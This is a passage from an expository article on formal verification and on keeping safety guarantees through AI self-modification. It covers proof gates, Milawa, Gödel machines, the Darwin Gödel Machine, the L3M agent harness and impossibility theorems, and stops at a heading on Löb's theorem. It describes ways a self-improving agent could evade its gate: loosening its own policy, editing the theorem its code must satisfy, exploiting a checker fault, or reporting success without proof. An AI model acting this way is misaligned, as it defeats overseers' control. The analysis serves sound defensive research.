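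At the next layer, a proof about machine code relies on a model of the processor's instructions. Early Pentium chips had a flaw, discovered by users in 1994, that gave wrong answers for some divisions, so even a program with a perfect proof could have computed wrong results on them. Chip makers now routinely use formal proof for arithmetic circuits. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, worked on processors that returned the right results. These processors did some work in advance and then discarded it, but the discarded work left traces in fast memory, and attackers could recover secrets by timing access to that memory. Standard instruction models left out these traces, so a proof of noninterference based on one would not have covered the leak.

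Processors also depend on firmware, low-level software that starts before the operating system. Malicious firmware could undermine every layer above it. Caliptra is a design for the part of a chip that decides which firmware may run. Anthropic's search found a flaw in Caliptra's update process that could have let unauthenticated firmware run. The maintainers had fixed it by the time of publication.

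No theorem guarantees that a physical memory cell keeps its value. Radiation occasionally flips a bit, and in some memory chips an attacker can flip bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of cells (Rowhammer). Error-correcting memory makes such errors rarer, but the guarantee is still only probabilistic. Inc. Russia quotes Will Wilson, head of the testing company Antithesis, as warning that proof doesn't protect against hardware failures. He adds that his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its tests still found flaws afterwards. Antithesis sells testing, so he has a commercial interest in this view.

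### Proofs that join up

Separate proofs about a program and its compiler don't automatically combine. Let $\mathrm{Runs}_S(p)$ be the runs that the source language allows for program $p$, and $\mathrm{Runs}_M(m)$ the runs of machine code $m$. The two theorems are

$$\mathrm{Runs}_S(p) \subseteq \mathrm{Spec} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Runs}_M(\mathrm{compile}(p)) \subseteq \mathrm{Runs}_S(p)$$

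Together, the theorems about the program and the compiler imply that every run of the machine code meets the specification, but only if both define $\mathrm{Runs}_S$ the same way. If the program's proof assumes that a string function returns the empty string, and the compiler's proof allows it to return the whole string, both theorems can be true while the program misbehaves.

**End-to-end verification** means that the proofs connect all the layers, from the specification down to the machine code that runs, or even to the hardware. Each proof assumes about the layer below exactly what that layer's proof establishes.

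Early verified systems often failed where verified code met unverified code. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk and other services. Three were in specifications, including IronFleet's, which did not require each request to be carried out exactly once. Two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered. Nine years later, the tests of lean-zip, whose proofs were written by AI, show the same pattern on a smaller scale.

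Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues published an end-to-end proof in 2021 for a device that receives network packets and switches a light on or off. A single theorem in Rocq covers its application code, drivers, compiler and RISC-V processor. The specification describes only inputs and outputs. After starting up, the device repeatedly receives a valid command and sets the light accordingly, receives an invalid packet and ignores it, or finds that no packet has arrived.

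Joining the proofs makes the trusted computing base smaller, because the definitions of the source language and the instruction set don't appear in the final theorem. If the definition of the instruction set were wrong about an instruction that mattered, the proof of the processor or the compiler would fail, so nobody has to trust that definition.

Rocq's kernel and the description of inputs and outputs must still be correct, and the separate network chip must behave as described. The unverified tools that turned the processor's design into a circuit must have done so correctly, and the circuit must work physically. The theorem states a safety property, so a device that stopped responding would still satisfy it, and it doesn't cover timing. The light switch is also a very small system, and nobody has a comparable proof for a Linux server.

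### Does end-to-end verification stop deliberate attacks?

Supporters of end-to-end verification argue that it resists deliberate subversion as well as accidental bugs, even if the specification never mentions attacks. If a malformed packet let an attacker run their own code on the light switch, they could turn on the light without a valid command. The specification forbids this, and the theorem rules it out for every packet. So no packet can give an attacker that kind of control, whether through a buffer overflow or a technique nobody has invented yet.

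For the argument to work, the specification only has to exclude one behaviour that an attacker with full control could produce. A machine-level proof that the payroll program connects only to payroll.example would be enough, because an attacker who could run arbitrary code in the program could make it connect somewhere else.

The proof rules out only attacks that give enough control to violate the specification. If an attacker could change only the total that the payroll program sends, the network policy would still hold. A stronger specification rules out more of these limited attacks.

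The proof must also cover the layer where the attack takes place. The lean-zip theorem rules out many behaviours, but the buffer overflow was in the runtime, which the theorem does not cover. An attacker might have used the overflow to run their own code while the theorem remained true. An end-to-end proof would have included the runtime and failed at the sum 24 + n, because that sum can wrap around.

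Faults in the trusted computing base are more dangerous under attack than you would expect from how rarely they occur by accident. The counter overflow in Lean's runtime would almost never lead to a false theorem by chance, because the exploit needed a specially built input and at least 18 GB of free memory, but an attacker can supply both. Memory errors are also rare by chance, but an attacker can try to cause them with Rowhammer.

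How much a bug in the proof kernel matters also depends on who the attacker is. Someone who only sends packets to a finished device can't change its proof, so the bug is of little use to them if the original proof was valid. But if the attacker wrote the code, a kernel bug undermines the whole safety argument, because the theorem itself may be false. Proof-carrying code is meant for cases where the code's author may be an attacker. AI systems have now helped people find several kernel bugs in a few months.

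Recipients can make this attack harder. They can check each proof with current versions of more than one kernel, as Lean advises for bugs that survive the export of a proof, and reject any theorem that relies on unexpected axioms. They can also refuse submissions that contain programs for building proofs and accept only ordinary source code, which would have stopped the July exploit before it reached the kernel. But honest authors often use such programs to automate long proofs, and they would have to do without them.

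## How could a guarantee be carried through a history of self-improvement?

An AI system that rewrites its own code every week has 52 successors after a year, and a proof about the original applies to none of them. **Self-modification** means that a system replaces some of its own code, tools or learned parameters. The natural way to keep a guarantee through self-modification is induction, as in a proof about a loop. Each step installs a successor, and the invariant is that the running version obeys the safety policy.

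### The premises of the induction

Let $v_0, v_1, v_2, \ldots$ be the successive versions, and let $\mathrm{Safe}(v)$ mean that every run of $v$ obeys the policy. A fixed checker $C$ receives a version and a certificate, and accepts or rejects. The scheme has four premises:

- Start: $\mathrm{Safe}(v_0)$.
- Gate: the system installs $v_{n+1}$ only with a certificate $c$ such that $C(v_{n+1}, c)$ accepts.
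- Soundness: if $C(v, c)$ accepts, then $\mathrm{Safe}(v)$.
- No bypass: the gate is the only way to change the running code, and no version can alter the gate, the checker or the policy.

It follows that $\mathrm{Safe}(v_n)$ holds for every $n$. As in proof-carrying code, it doesn't matter who wrote a version or why.

If the gate runs on a separate machine that no version can reach, each version is safe because of its own certificate, even if its predecessor wasn't. But the gate often shares a machine with the code it guards, so a version that could write anywhere in memory could overwrite the gate. The policy must then forbid overwriting the gate, and the argument becomes an induction. Since $v_n$ obeys the policy, the gate is still intact when $v_{n+1}$ arrives, so $v_{n+1}$ obeys the policy too. If one version violated the policy, it could end the guarantee for all later versions.

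An update can also break some policies even when each version obeys them on its own. For example, suppose a program may not send anything after reading a file. If version 0 reads a file and version 1 then replaces it and sends a message, the rule is broken, although version 0 sent nothing and version 1 read nothing. The record of whether a read has happened must therefore survive the update, and version 1's certificate must cover every state that version 0 could leave behind. An allow-list for connections doesn't have this problem, because whether a connection is allowed doesn't depend on what happened before it.

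### Three generations of the payroll program

Suppose an AI agent maintains the payroll program from earlier, which may connect only to payroll.example on port 443. Each time the gate installs a version, it adds a log entry containing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same fingerprint. The hashes in this example are invented and shortened.

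| Version | Change | Code | Policy | Certificate | Previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original, which tests the host before connecting | 3f9a | c210 | 71be | none |
| 1 | Adds up salaries while reading the file | 8d04 | c210 | e553 | a6f1 |
| 2 | Tries the connection up to three times | 52c7 | c210 | 09ad | 4b8e |

Version 1 changes only the arithmetic, so its proof about connections is almost the same as before. Version 1 still needs its own certificate, because the old one covers only the code with hash 3f9a.

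For version 2, the agent first proposes to contact backup.example when the payroll server doesn't answer. The verification condition then requires (backup.example, 443) to be on the list. It isn't, so no valid certificate exists, and version 1 keeps running. The agent then proposes to retry payroll.example instead. The loop invariant host = "payroll.example" holds at the start because of the test, and no pass through the loop changes the host, so the checker accepts this version.

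Whenever the program starts, a loader compares the program's hash with the one in the latest log entry. If someone has swapped in another file, the hashes differ and the loader refuses to run it. Changing an old entry breaks the link from the next one. An attacker who could rewrite the whole log could repair all the links, so the owner should keep a copy of the latest hash where the attacker can't change it.

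If the checker turns out to have a bug, like the one in Lean's kernel in July, the owner could also use the log to recheck the certificates with a repaired kernel and go back to the last version before the first certificate that fails.

### Which changes the induction covers

| Change | What must be shown | Does the old guarantee continue? |
|---|---|---|
| New code, same policy | The new code obeys the policy | Yes |
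| Stricter policy | The new policy implies the old one, and the running code obeys it | Yes |
| Looser policy | That the extra freedom is acceptable, which is not a question for the checker | No |
| New checker | Whatever it accepts, the old checker could have proved | Yes |
| New learned parameters | Nothing new, if the proof allows the model any output; otherwise, a proof about the model | Only in the first case |

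For a network policy, "stricter" means the new allow-list is a subset of the old one, which a program can easily check. The running version may not satisfy the new list, so it needs a new certificate before the change takes effect. A stricter policy can still be bad, since an empty list would make the payroll program useless.

Adding backup.example to the list loosens the policy. The agent could then easily prove that its rejected proposal obeys the new list, but this wouldn't show that the backup server should receive payroll data. An agent that can loosen its own policy could get almost any program through the gate, so the decision to loosen it has to come from outside the agent.

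*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) builds this asymmetry into an agent runtime called Antahkarana. The system can propose changes only to its policy rules. It adopts stricter rules automatically, but a human must approve any looser ones. Every real-world action requires a single-use token, which a control component issues after approving the action. A chain of hashes links the records of all decisions.

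The evidence for this design is weaker than a proof about the code. Soni checked a simplified model of the runtime with 291 reachable states and found no way for an action to bypass the control component. To show that the checker could detect a bypass, he also gave it models he had broken on purpose, and it found a bypass in four steps. He used a million artificial traces to test whether the model matched the code. The original safety rules then held unchanged through six more releases, while the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. These results come from one author testing his own system, although he has released the tests for others to run.

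Retraining changes a model's learned parameters, but Moon and Varshney's proof remains valid because it holds whatever action the model returns. A policy about what the model itself will do would need a proof about the model.

### How Milawa replaced its own checker

Replacing the checker sounds circular, because the old checker has to approve the program that will take over its job. Milawa, a theorem prover, did this ten times. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe its kernel, 1,700 lines of Lisp with an initial proof checker that accepts only proofs written out in the most basic steps. A command called `switch` installs a different checker, but only after the user has proved a "fidelity claim" about it. If $K$ is the original checker and $K'$ the new one, the claim is roughly

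$$\forall x:\ K'(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists p:\ K(p) \wedge \mathrm{conclusion}(p) = \mathrm{conclusion}(x)$$

Everything the new checker accepts must also have a proof that the original checker would have accepted, though that proof may be much longer. So the new checker can allow shorter proofs, but it can't make anything new provable.

For example, suppose a proof has established "A or B" and needs "B or A". The original checker requires two more steps: stating "not A or A", which is always true, and combining the two lines by a basic rule. The second checker accepts the swap as one step. To justify this, the developers wrote a function that expands every such swap into basic steps, and proved that the original checker always accepts the result.

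Milawa has eleven levels of checker, and each level checks the fidelity proof for the next. *Milawa*, from the project behind the closely related prover ACL2, explains that if we trust A and A has verified B, we can trust B, and if B has verified C, we can trust C too.

The intermediate levels were necessary because direct proofs were too large. Davis and Myreen compare proofs of one theorem, about the part of Milawa that evaluates expressions, at each level. The attempt at level 1 failed after using more than 25 GB of memory. At level 2, the proof had about 8.3 billion memory cells and took nearly nine hours to check. At level 11, it had 27 million cells and took under three minutes. The fidelity proof for level 2 took up 1.7 GB, and the full sequence of levels took five days to check on Milawa's verified Lisp system.

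All of this depends on the first checker. Davis and Myreen used HOL4 to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel follows it, and that the verified Lisp system runs the kernel correctly on a model of an x86 processor. About 400 lines of start-up code remain unverified. The verified Lisp system matters because the fidelity claim covers the new checker's logical definition, while the computer runs its compiled code. In Lean, a difference between a definition and its compiled code let `native_decide` accept a false theorem.

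People planned Milawa's levels, so Milawa isn't an example of unaided self-improvement. The method can't install a checker with stronger axioms, because such a checker could prove statements that the original never could. It also doesn't let a logic prove its own soundness, which Löb's theorem restricts.

### How errors accumulate

Most self-improving systems use tests to decide which changes to accept. Suppose a test suite wrongly accepts an unsafe change 0.1 per cent of the time, independently for each change. The chance that it accepts at least one of $N$ unsafe changes is then $1 - 0.999^N$, which is 9.5 per cent for 100 unsafe changes, 63 per cent for 1,000 and 99.3 per cent for 5,000. One error may be enough to end the guarantee if the unsafe version can then alter the tests. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a system that searches for changes that pass will tend to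 find the weak spots in its tests.

A test gate can limit the total risk by becoming stricter over time. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a gate that gives each change a shrinking share of a fixed error budget. For example, with a total budget of 5 per cent, the first change might get 2.5 per cent, the second 1.25 per cent, and so on. The shares never add up to more than 5 per cent, however many changes follow, and this bound holds even if the tests aren't independent. But the tenth change must pass a test with an error rate of about 0.005 per cent, which takes a lot of evidence, and the gate may end up refusing every change. The test also establishes only that a change improves the measured score, so the guarantee doesn't cover safety unless the score does.

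A fault in a fixed proof checker behaves differently. The checker either has the fault from the start or never does, and a faulty one accepts the same bad certificate every time. Let $f$ be the probability that the checker has an exploitable fault, and $h$ the probability that any one unsafe change exploits the fault if it exists. Assuming independent attempts, the probability of at least one error is

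$$f\,\bigl(1 - (1-h)^N\bigr) \;\le\; f$$

If $f$ is 1 per cent, the risk stays at or below 1 per cent for the whole history. A fixed test suite also gives repeatable answers, but it almost certainly has blind spots, so its $f$ is close to 1 and the formula becomes the earlier one.

The disadvantage is that a system that finds one fault in the checker can use it to get any number of unsafe versions accepted. A gap in the policy has the same effect. For example, if the policy doesn't count address lookups as connections, every generation can leak data through them and still have a valid certificate.

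A proof gate also has drawbacks even when it works. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that a system which stops for verification after each change is unavailable during verification and must give up safe actions whose proofs are too complex for the checker. If a change isn't certified, the old version keeps running, with any faults the policy doesn't cover.

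### Proving that a change is beneficial

So far, the gate has required a proof that a successor is safe. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a self-improving system that requires a proof that each change is beneficial. Its initial program contains an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, the environment and a utility function, which measures success. The searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof that

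$$\text{expected utility if it switches now} \;>\; \text{expected utility if it doesn't}$$

When a Gödel machine finds a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than continuing to search, it runs the replacement, which may rewrite anything, including the proof searcher. The utility of continuing includes everything the machine might gain from further search, so the proof also shows that waiting for a better replacement isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber calls such changes globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the chosen measure of utility.

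This proof is harder to find than a safety proof. Proving that a new payroll program connects to only one host requires reasoning about the program, but proving that it will bring higher utility also requires a formal model of the environment, including how users and other computers will respond. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement whose usefulness it can't prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it lacks the time and memory.

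Proving that a change is useful also doesn't prove that it is safe. If the utility function rewards fast reports but doesn't penalize unlisted connections, a provably useful change may open one. Because the machine can rewrite its own proof searcher, it doesn't have the fixed checker that the induction needs.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to turn a self-improvement loop based on evaluation into a Gödel machine. The evaluator must require a valid proof that a change is useful before accepting it, and a systematic proof search must replace the component that proposes changes. If the search runs out of time, the system leaves its code unchanged.

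Zhang, Hu and colleagues give up the proof of benefit. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), they write that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice. Their system, DGM, starts with one coding agent, built around a language model that never changes. In each round:

1. DGM chooses an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
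3. DGM tests the new agent on coding tasks, and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of the SWE-bench problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. The improvements included more precise editing tools and choosing among several attempts at a problem. They also helped when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used for SWE-bench. With the newer model, the original agent scored 19.0 per cent and the improved one 59.5.

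The archive matters because improvement wasn't steady. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a rule that required a higher score each time would have rejected them. A Gödel machine could have accepted them only with a proof that they would lead to improvement later.

The scores are also noisy. Many agents were tested on only 60 SWE-bench tasks. With that few tasks, the standard error of a 50 per cent score is about 6.5 percentage points, so a small measured improvement could easily be due to chance.

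None of these tests checks a safety policy. Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks omit properties such as safety, self-improvement could make the system worse in those respects over many generations. They ran the agents in sandboxes with time limits, and kept a record of every change for people to review. They found no harmful behaviour. DGM can't modify the outer loop that selects agents and maintains the archive, but that loop doesn't check proofs.

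Later systems have mostly continued in this direction. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of how productive a whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works. A system could combine performance tests with safety proofs by requiring a successor to have both a better score and a certificate that it obeys the policy. This would not require a proof that the change is useful.

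### L3M: new tools with no new authority

L3M, Amazon's harness for AI agents (Eisenach, George et al., 30 September 2026), applies machine-checked proof to one kind of self-modification, in which agents write new tools for themselves. The harness is written in Lean, and its agents can write tools in Lean too, so the language's type checker can restrict what the tools do.

Each agent has a "grant", a record of what it may do, and a human issues the first one. When the agent starts, L3M creates a capability token for each permission, such as access to a directory or to listed network hosts. Every operation that affects the outside world requires a token. An agent that only has a token for payroll.example can't give its tools a token for another host.

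Suppose an agent often searches a project for unfinished work. Doing this file by file takes many calls to the model, so the agent writes a short "sealed program" to do the search. Before offering the program as a tool, L3M makes three checks:

- The seal. The program must be a single Lean expression. It can't contain tactics (programs that build proofs), unsafe code, new axioms or anything that creates a token. L3M checks the program's form before Lean processes it fully, because that processing can itself run code.
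- The type. The program must declare which kinds of operation it uses, and it can reach the outside world only through those. If it fetches a web page without declaring network access, it doesn't compile.
- The permissions. The agent's own tokens must cover everything the program declares.

The search program's declaration covers only reading files, so the agent can use it without further approval. In the induction, the code is new, but the policy, the agent's grant, stays the same.

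Eisenach and colleagues list seven main guarantees with the assumptions behind them.

| Guarantee | What the theorem establishes | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Confinement | A file tool can't name a path that climbs out of the agent's directories | Symbolic links (files that point elsewhere), which L3M checks at run time |
| Narrowing authority | A new agent's grant is no wider than its parent's, and no agent can extend its own | Permissions that a human adds later |
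| Tokens need a grant | L3M creates tokens only for permissions in the grant | Forgery of tokens, which checks during the build prevent |
| Limited budget | A parent can't lend its children more than it has | Later loans and repayments |
| Self-extension adds no authority | An accepted program directly names only approved definitions | Lean's processing of the program, and the code that carries out operations |
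| Compulsory review | Under default settings, a tool always gets a review if its effects are irreversible and no token limits them | Whether the reviewer judges correctly |
| Undo | Undoing a recorded edit restores the old contents | Git's storage, which the theorem assumes returns the data it saved |

The theorem behind the self-extension guarantee is narrower than the guarantee's name suggests, because it covers only the definitions that a program names directly. Eisenach and colleagues argue from the design that the checks together confine a malicious program, and they have tested this, but they haven't proved it. They also say that they have no safety theorem for a whole session.

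A descendant's permissions can exceed the grant of the first agent in its family, because a child also receives access to its parent's own Git branches, which the parent's stored grant doesn't list. This is easy to miss, but formalising the guarantees exposed it, and the proof assistant confirmed a counterexample. The correct theorem adds these branches to the bound on a descendant's permissions.

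The seal also seems to protect against the kind of attack that broke Lean's kernel in July. That attack needed a specially constructed type definition, which a single expression can't contain. The protection matters because the paper describes a build with Lean 4.32.0, which is older than 4.32.2, the release whose notes describe the bug.

L3M ties some approvals to hashes, much as the payroll log does. A human can approve a build script, and L3M then stores a hash of the script and the files it uses. If an agent edits any of them, the approval no longer applies.

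### What L3M's restrictions cost

Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where an agent works in a container and automatic tests check the result. Claude Opus 5 attempted each task three times. The researchers compared L3M with Claude Code with its permission checks turned off. "Shell" means the agent could run general commands.

| Configuration | Solved within three attempts | Million tokens per successful attempt |
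|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, no permission checks | 59.5% | 4.43 |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 7.70 |
| L3M with a shell and review, disputed calls refused | 43.2% | 12.81 |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% | 7.74 |
| L3M without a shell or self-written programs | 24.3% | 6.17 |

Without a shell, every tool is either reversible or limited by a token. The researchers write that this version does about two thirds as well as L3M with a shell. The percentages in the table match this, but the number of successful attempts fell by almost half, from 34 to 18. This version also solved fewer than half as many tasks as Claude Code. L3M did worse than Claude Code even with a shell, so some of that difference comes from L3M itself, which nobody had tuned.

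Programs that the agents wrote themselves made little difference. The gain from 24.3 to 27.0 per cent is one more task out of 37, and only five of the 18 successful attempts used such a program. The instructions didn't encourage the agents to write them, so the experiment is weak evidence of how useful they could be.

A second model judged whether each shell command was safe, and the agent could defend its choice, switch to a safer tool or withdraw the command. This review added a lot of overhead but didn't noticeably change the success rate. The second model eventually judged about 90 per cent of commands safe, and 2.4 per cent ended in a disagreement that a human would have had to settle. The evaluation contained no attacks, so it doesn't test the parts of the security argument that have no proof.

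### When the system can change the theorem

L3M's source code is a Lean program that an agent could improve. If a change breaks one of the theorems, the new version doesn't build. But Eisenach and colleagues note that an agent can also edit the theorem so that the changed code satisfies it. This would loosen the policy while looking like a routine update. They recommend that a party with a separate grant hold the specification and evaluation criteria, and judge every candidate, including any assumptions its proofs use, against them. They report no results from improving L3M or its agents in this way.

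*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) applies the same separation to agents that rewrite their own code for finding mathematical proofs. Some of that code is close to the scoring system, so an agent might learn to report success without proving anything. A fixed program therefore rechecks the original statement and the proof with a trusted copy of Lean instead of relying on the agent's report. It also rejects commands that could substitute an easier theorem. The agent may still change itself for the worse, because the proofs determine which results count but don't restrict how it changes itself.

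## What do the impossibility theorems forbid?

The induction over versions needs a certificate for every successor, but no method can produce one for every safe program. Several preprints from 2026 conclude that nobody can verify a general or self-improving AI system. The classical theorems behind them mostly concern a verifier that must classify every program correctly. A gate that may return "unproved" has a weaker requirement to meet. Löb's theorem still affects such a gate when a successor chooses its actions by proving that they are safe.

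### Rice's theorem

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. Suppose a program D could. Then we could write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses D to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. If D outputs "halts", G loops forever, and otherwise G halts. When G is given its own text, D's output is wrong either way.

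The same difficulty affects the network policy. Take any machine M and input w, and build this program:

    simulate M on w, with no outside effects
    connect("other.example", 443)

The program reaches the second line only if M halts on w, so it violates the policy exactly when M halts. An algorithm that correctly sorted all programs into safe and unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Pérez-Acle uses this construction and credits it to Alfonseca and colleagues.

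**Rice's theorem**, from 1953, generalises the argument. Let $\varphi_x$ be the function that program $x$ computes, which may be undefined for some inputs because the program may never halt on them. Let $P$ be a set that contains at least one such function but not all of them. Then no algorithm can decide, for every $x$, whether $\varphi_x \in P$.

Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita gives the standard proof in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Assume the function that never answers is outside $P$ (if it is inside, swap $P$ with its complement), and pick a program q whose function is in $P$. Given M and w, build a program that simulates M on w and, if the simulation halts, computes q's answer to its own input. If M halts on w, the new program computes the same function as q, which is in $P$. If M doesn't halt, the new program never answers,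 so its function is outside $P$. An algorithm that decided membership in $P$ would again solve the halting problem.

Rice's theorem is about what programs compute, so it doesn't cover properties of their text. An algorithm can easily decide whether a program contains a connect instruction.

### What a gate loses by refusing unproved programs

Rice's theorem allows a proof gate because the gate only has to be right when it accepts a program, whereas a perfect judge must also be right when it rejects one. For example, a gate that accepts only programs with no connect instruction never lets a forbidden connection through, if its list of such instructions is complete. But it also refuses the payroll program, which is safe. A gate that accepts certificates can admit many more programs, but it will always refuse some safe ones.

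Pérez-Acle gives an example based on the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A program checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs a forbidden operation if it finds an exception. The program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Nobody has found an exception below $4 \times 10^{18}$, but the conjecture is still unproven, so nobody can currently write the certificate.

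He also shows how to construct, for any sound gate, a safe program that the gate must reject. The program q searches for a certificate that would make the gate accept q itself, and does something unsafe if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the gate would accept an unsafe program, so it wouldn't be sound. With a sound gate, the search therefore never succeeds, and q is safe but has no certificate. q is longer than the gate's checker by only a fixed amount. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and the extra code took up about 940 characters each time.

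In practice, this limit often matters little. Nobody needs q, and the author of the Goldbach program can make the proof easy by inserting a run-time test, as with proof-carrying code. If the conjecture is true, the new program behaves exactly like the original, because it never reaches the test. The same repair works for any policy that a program can enforce by testing each operation before performing it. Under such a policy, every safe program has a provably safe counterpart that does the same things slightly more slowly, so the gate rejects some safe programs without excluding any useful behaviour.

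This repair doesn't work for every policy. No test of a single operation can establish that the outputs don't depend on a secret, or that every request will eventually get an answer. For these policies, a refusal may mean giving up something useful or adding a restriction, such as a fixed schedule or a deadline.

### Can any set of checkable rules be complete?

Pérez-Acle's main theorem assumes that programs can express any computation and have no limit on time or memory, that the policy depends only on what a program visibly does, and that every verdict must come with finite evidence that a machine can check. He proves that, under these assumptions, no pair of rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones, can be complete for safety, secrecy or responsiveness.

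He acknowledges that the ingredients are classical, and Rice's theorem already implies much of the conclusion. One addition is an exact description of which requirements evidence can confirm for every program that meets them. They are the ones that a finite record of events can show to be met. Such a record can show that the program contacts the audit server when it starts, because nothing the program does later can undo the contact. But it can't show that the program never contacts any other server, because the next step could always be a violation.

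He also considers time limits. If programs may run for at most $T$ steps, a checker can determine whether a program misbehaves by running it for $T$ steps. But no checker that is always right can be much faster in every case, because a program can run the checker on itself and, if the verdict arrives in time, do the opposite. Again, this limit applies only if the checker must give an answer about every program. For the earlier copying routine, checking a proof by invariant takes no longer if the loop makes a billion passes instead of 64, but the gate has to refuse programs without such a proof.

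So the conclusion doesn't rule out proof gates. Pérez-Acle's last theorem shows that a gate can work if some checkable set contains every program the gate must accept and no forbidden program. He lists proof-carrying code as an example and notes that it omits infinitely many safe programs.

His experiments also suggest that ordinary programs rarely cause the problem. He ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small language. Sound methods decided whether 98.2 per cent of them were safe, and were never wrong. For secrecy, they decided only 42.6 per cent of the programs whose true status he could establish. Programs of four instructions are a poor guide to real software, so these percentages matter less than the qualitative finding that the hard cases are mostly programs designed to defeat the checker.

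### Does complexity make safe behaviour unprovable?

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, makes a stronger claim, that some compliant behaviour is too complex for any fixed proof system to certify. He encodes one interaction as a string $x$, made up of an input, an output and a policy, and writes $P(x)$ for "the output complies". The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$. His theorem says that a sound formal theory can't prove any statement of the form

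$$P(x) \wedge K(x) > n$$

once $n$ is large enough.

The proof is Gregory Chaitin's argument from 1974. Suppose the theory could prove such a statement for n = 1,000,000. A short program could then list the theory's proofs one by one until it found a proof of such a statement for that n, and print the $x$ in it. If the fixed part of this program takes 10,000 bits, and writing one million takes about 20 more, then roughly 10,020 bits are enough to print $x$. But the theory has proved that printing $x$ takes more than a million bits, so the theory isn't sound.

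The argument is correct, but it doesn't depend on the policy. The theory can't prove $K(x) > n$ for large $n$, so it can't prove the conjunction of $K(x) > n$ with any other statement. Hasan then states as a corollary that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because the corollary is about proving $P(x)$ alone.

It is also false for simple policies. Suppose the policy says that a message must go to payroll.example, and the message contains a million random bits. The complexity of $x$ is then about a million, but proving compliance only requires checking the address. This example meets Hasan's other assumption, that a fixed fraction of all strings of a given length comply, because the policy and address fix a constant number of bits and leave the rest free. Some policies do have compliant cases without proofs. An algorithm can list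 everything a theory proves, so if no algorithm can list all the compliant cases, a sound theory can't prove all of them. But this is a classical argument that doesn't use complexity.

Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each case. But he defines verification as the existence of such a proof, so if his corollary were true, the cases it describes would have no proof to attach.

### Does self-modification make safety unprovable?

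Gumbau Mezquita asks whether an algorithm can predict that a safe system will still be safe after it changes itself. He represents self-modification as a function $\Phi$ that takes the text of a program and returns the text of its successor. His theorem says that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its successor have the same status, meaning that both are safe or both are unsafe. It has four premises:

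- Safety is a property of the function a program computes, and a program that never answers counts as unsafe.
- Two programs that compute the same function have successors that compute the same function.
- The successor of a program that never answers is unsafe.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "has the same status as its successor". Rice's theorem requires only that some functions have the property and others don't. The premises ensure this, so the proof is valid.

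The first premise excludes the network policy, since a program that does nothing makes no forbidden connection. This is easy to fix, because the proof needs only one function that keeps its status after the change and one that doesn't. The second premise is harder to accept for systems that edit their own code, because the same edit can have different effects on two programs that behave alike but have different code.

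The fourth premise is the one that a proof gate removes. If program $x$ proposes a successor $y$ with certificate $c$, and $C$ is the gate's checker, the update is

$$\Phi(x) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } C(y, c) \text{ accepts} \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If $x$ is safe and the checker is sound, $\Phi(x)$ is safe in both cases, so no safe program has an unsafe successor. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem doesn't apply when $\Phi$ is limited to suitable changes, which means giving up some self-improvement. But he says that proof-carrying code with a pause for checking solves only the problem of timing, since nothing guarantees that the recheck is correct. A sound checker does guarantee that whatever it accepts is safe, though nobody can guarantee that every safe successor will get a certificate.

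The theorem doesn't support his much broader corollary. He concludes there that no algorithm can tell whether a program known to be safe will have a safe successor, and that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. The first claim fails if $\Phi$ replaces every program with the same unsafe one. All four premises then hold, and it is undecidable whether an arbitrary program keeps its status as safe or unsafe, because it is undecidable whether the program was safe in the first place. But a program known to be safe always has an unsafe successor, so an algorithm can give the right answer for every such program. The payroll program is a counterexample to the claim about certification, because its versions behave differently from one another and each has a certificate.

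Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervision by other AI systems leads to an endless regress, because a supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises and must itself change over time. A proof checker doesn't have to be that general or change over time. Necula and Lee's checker, for example, was a short program that never modified itself, yet it could check arbitrary machine code. Another theorem shows that any honest verifier that only observes a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs can be fooled at every stage of the system's evolution. This limits testing but doesn't apply to proof checkers, which work from the code.

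### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

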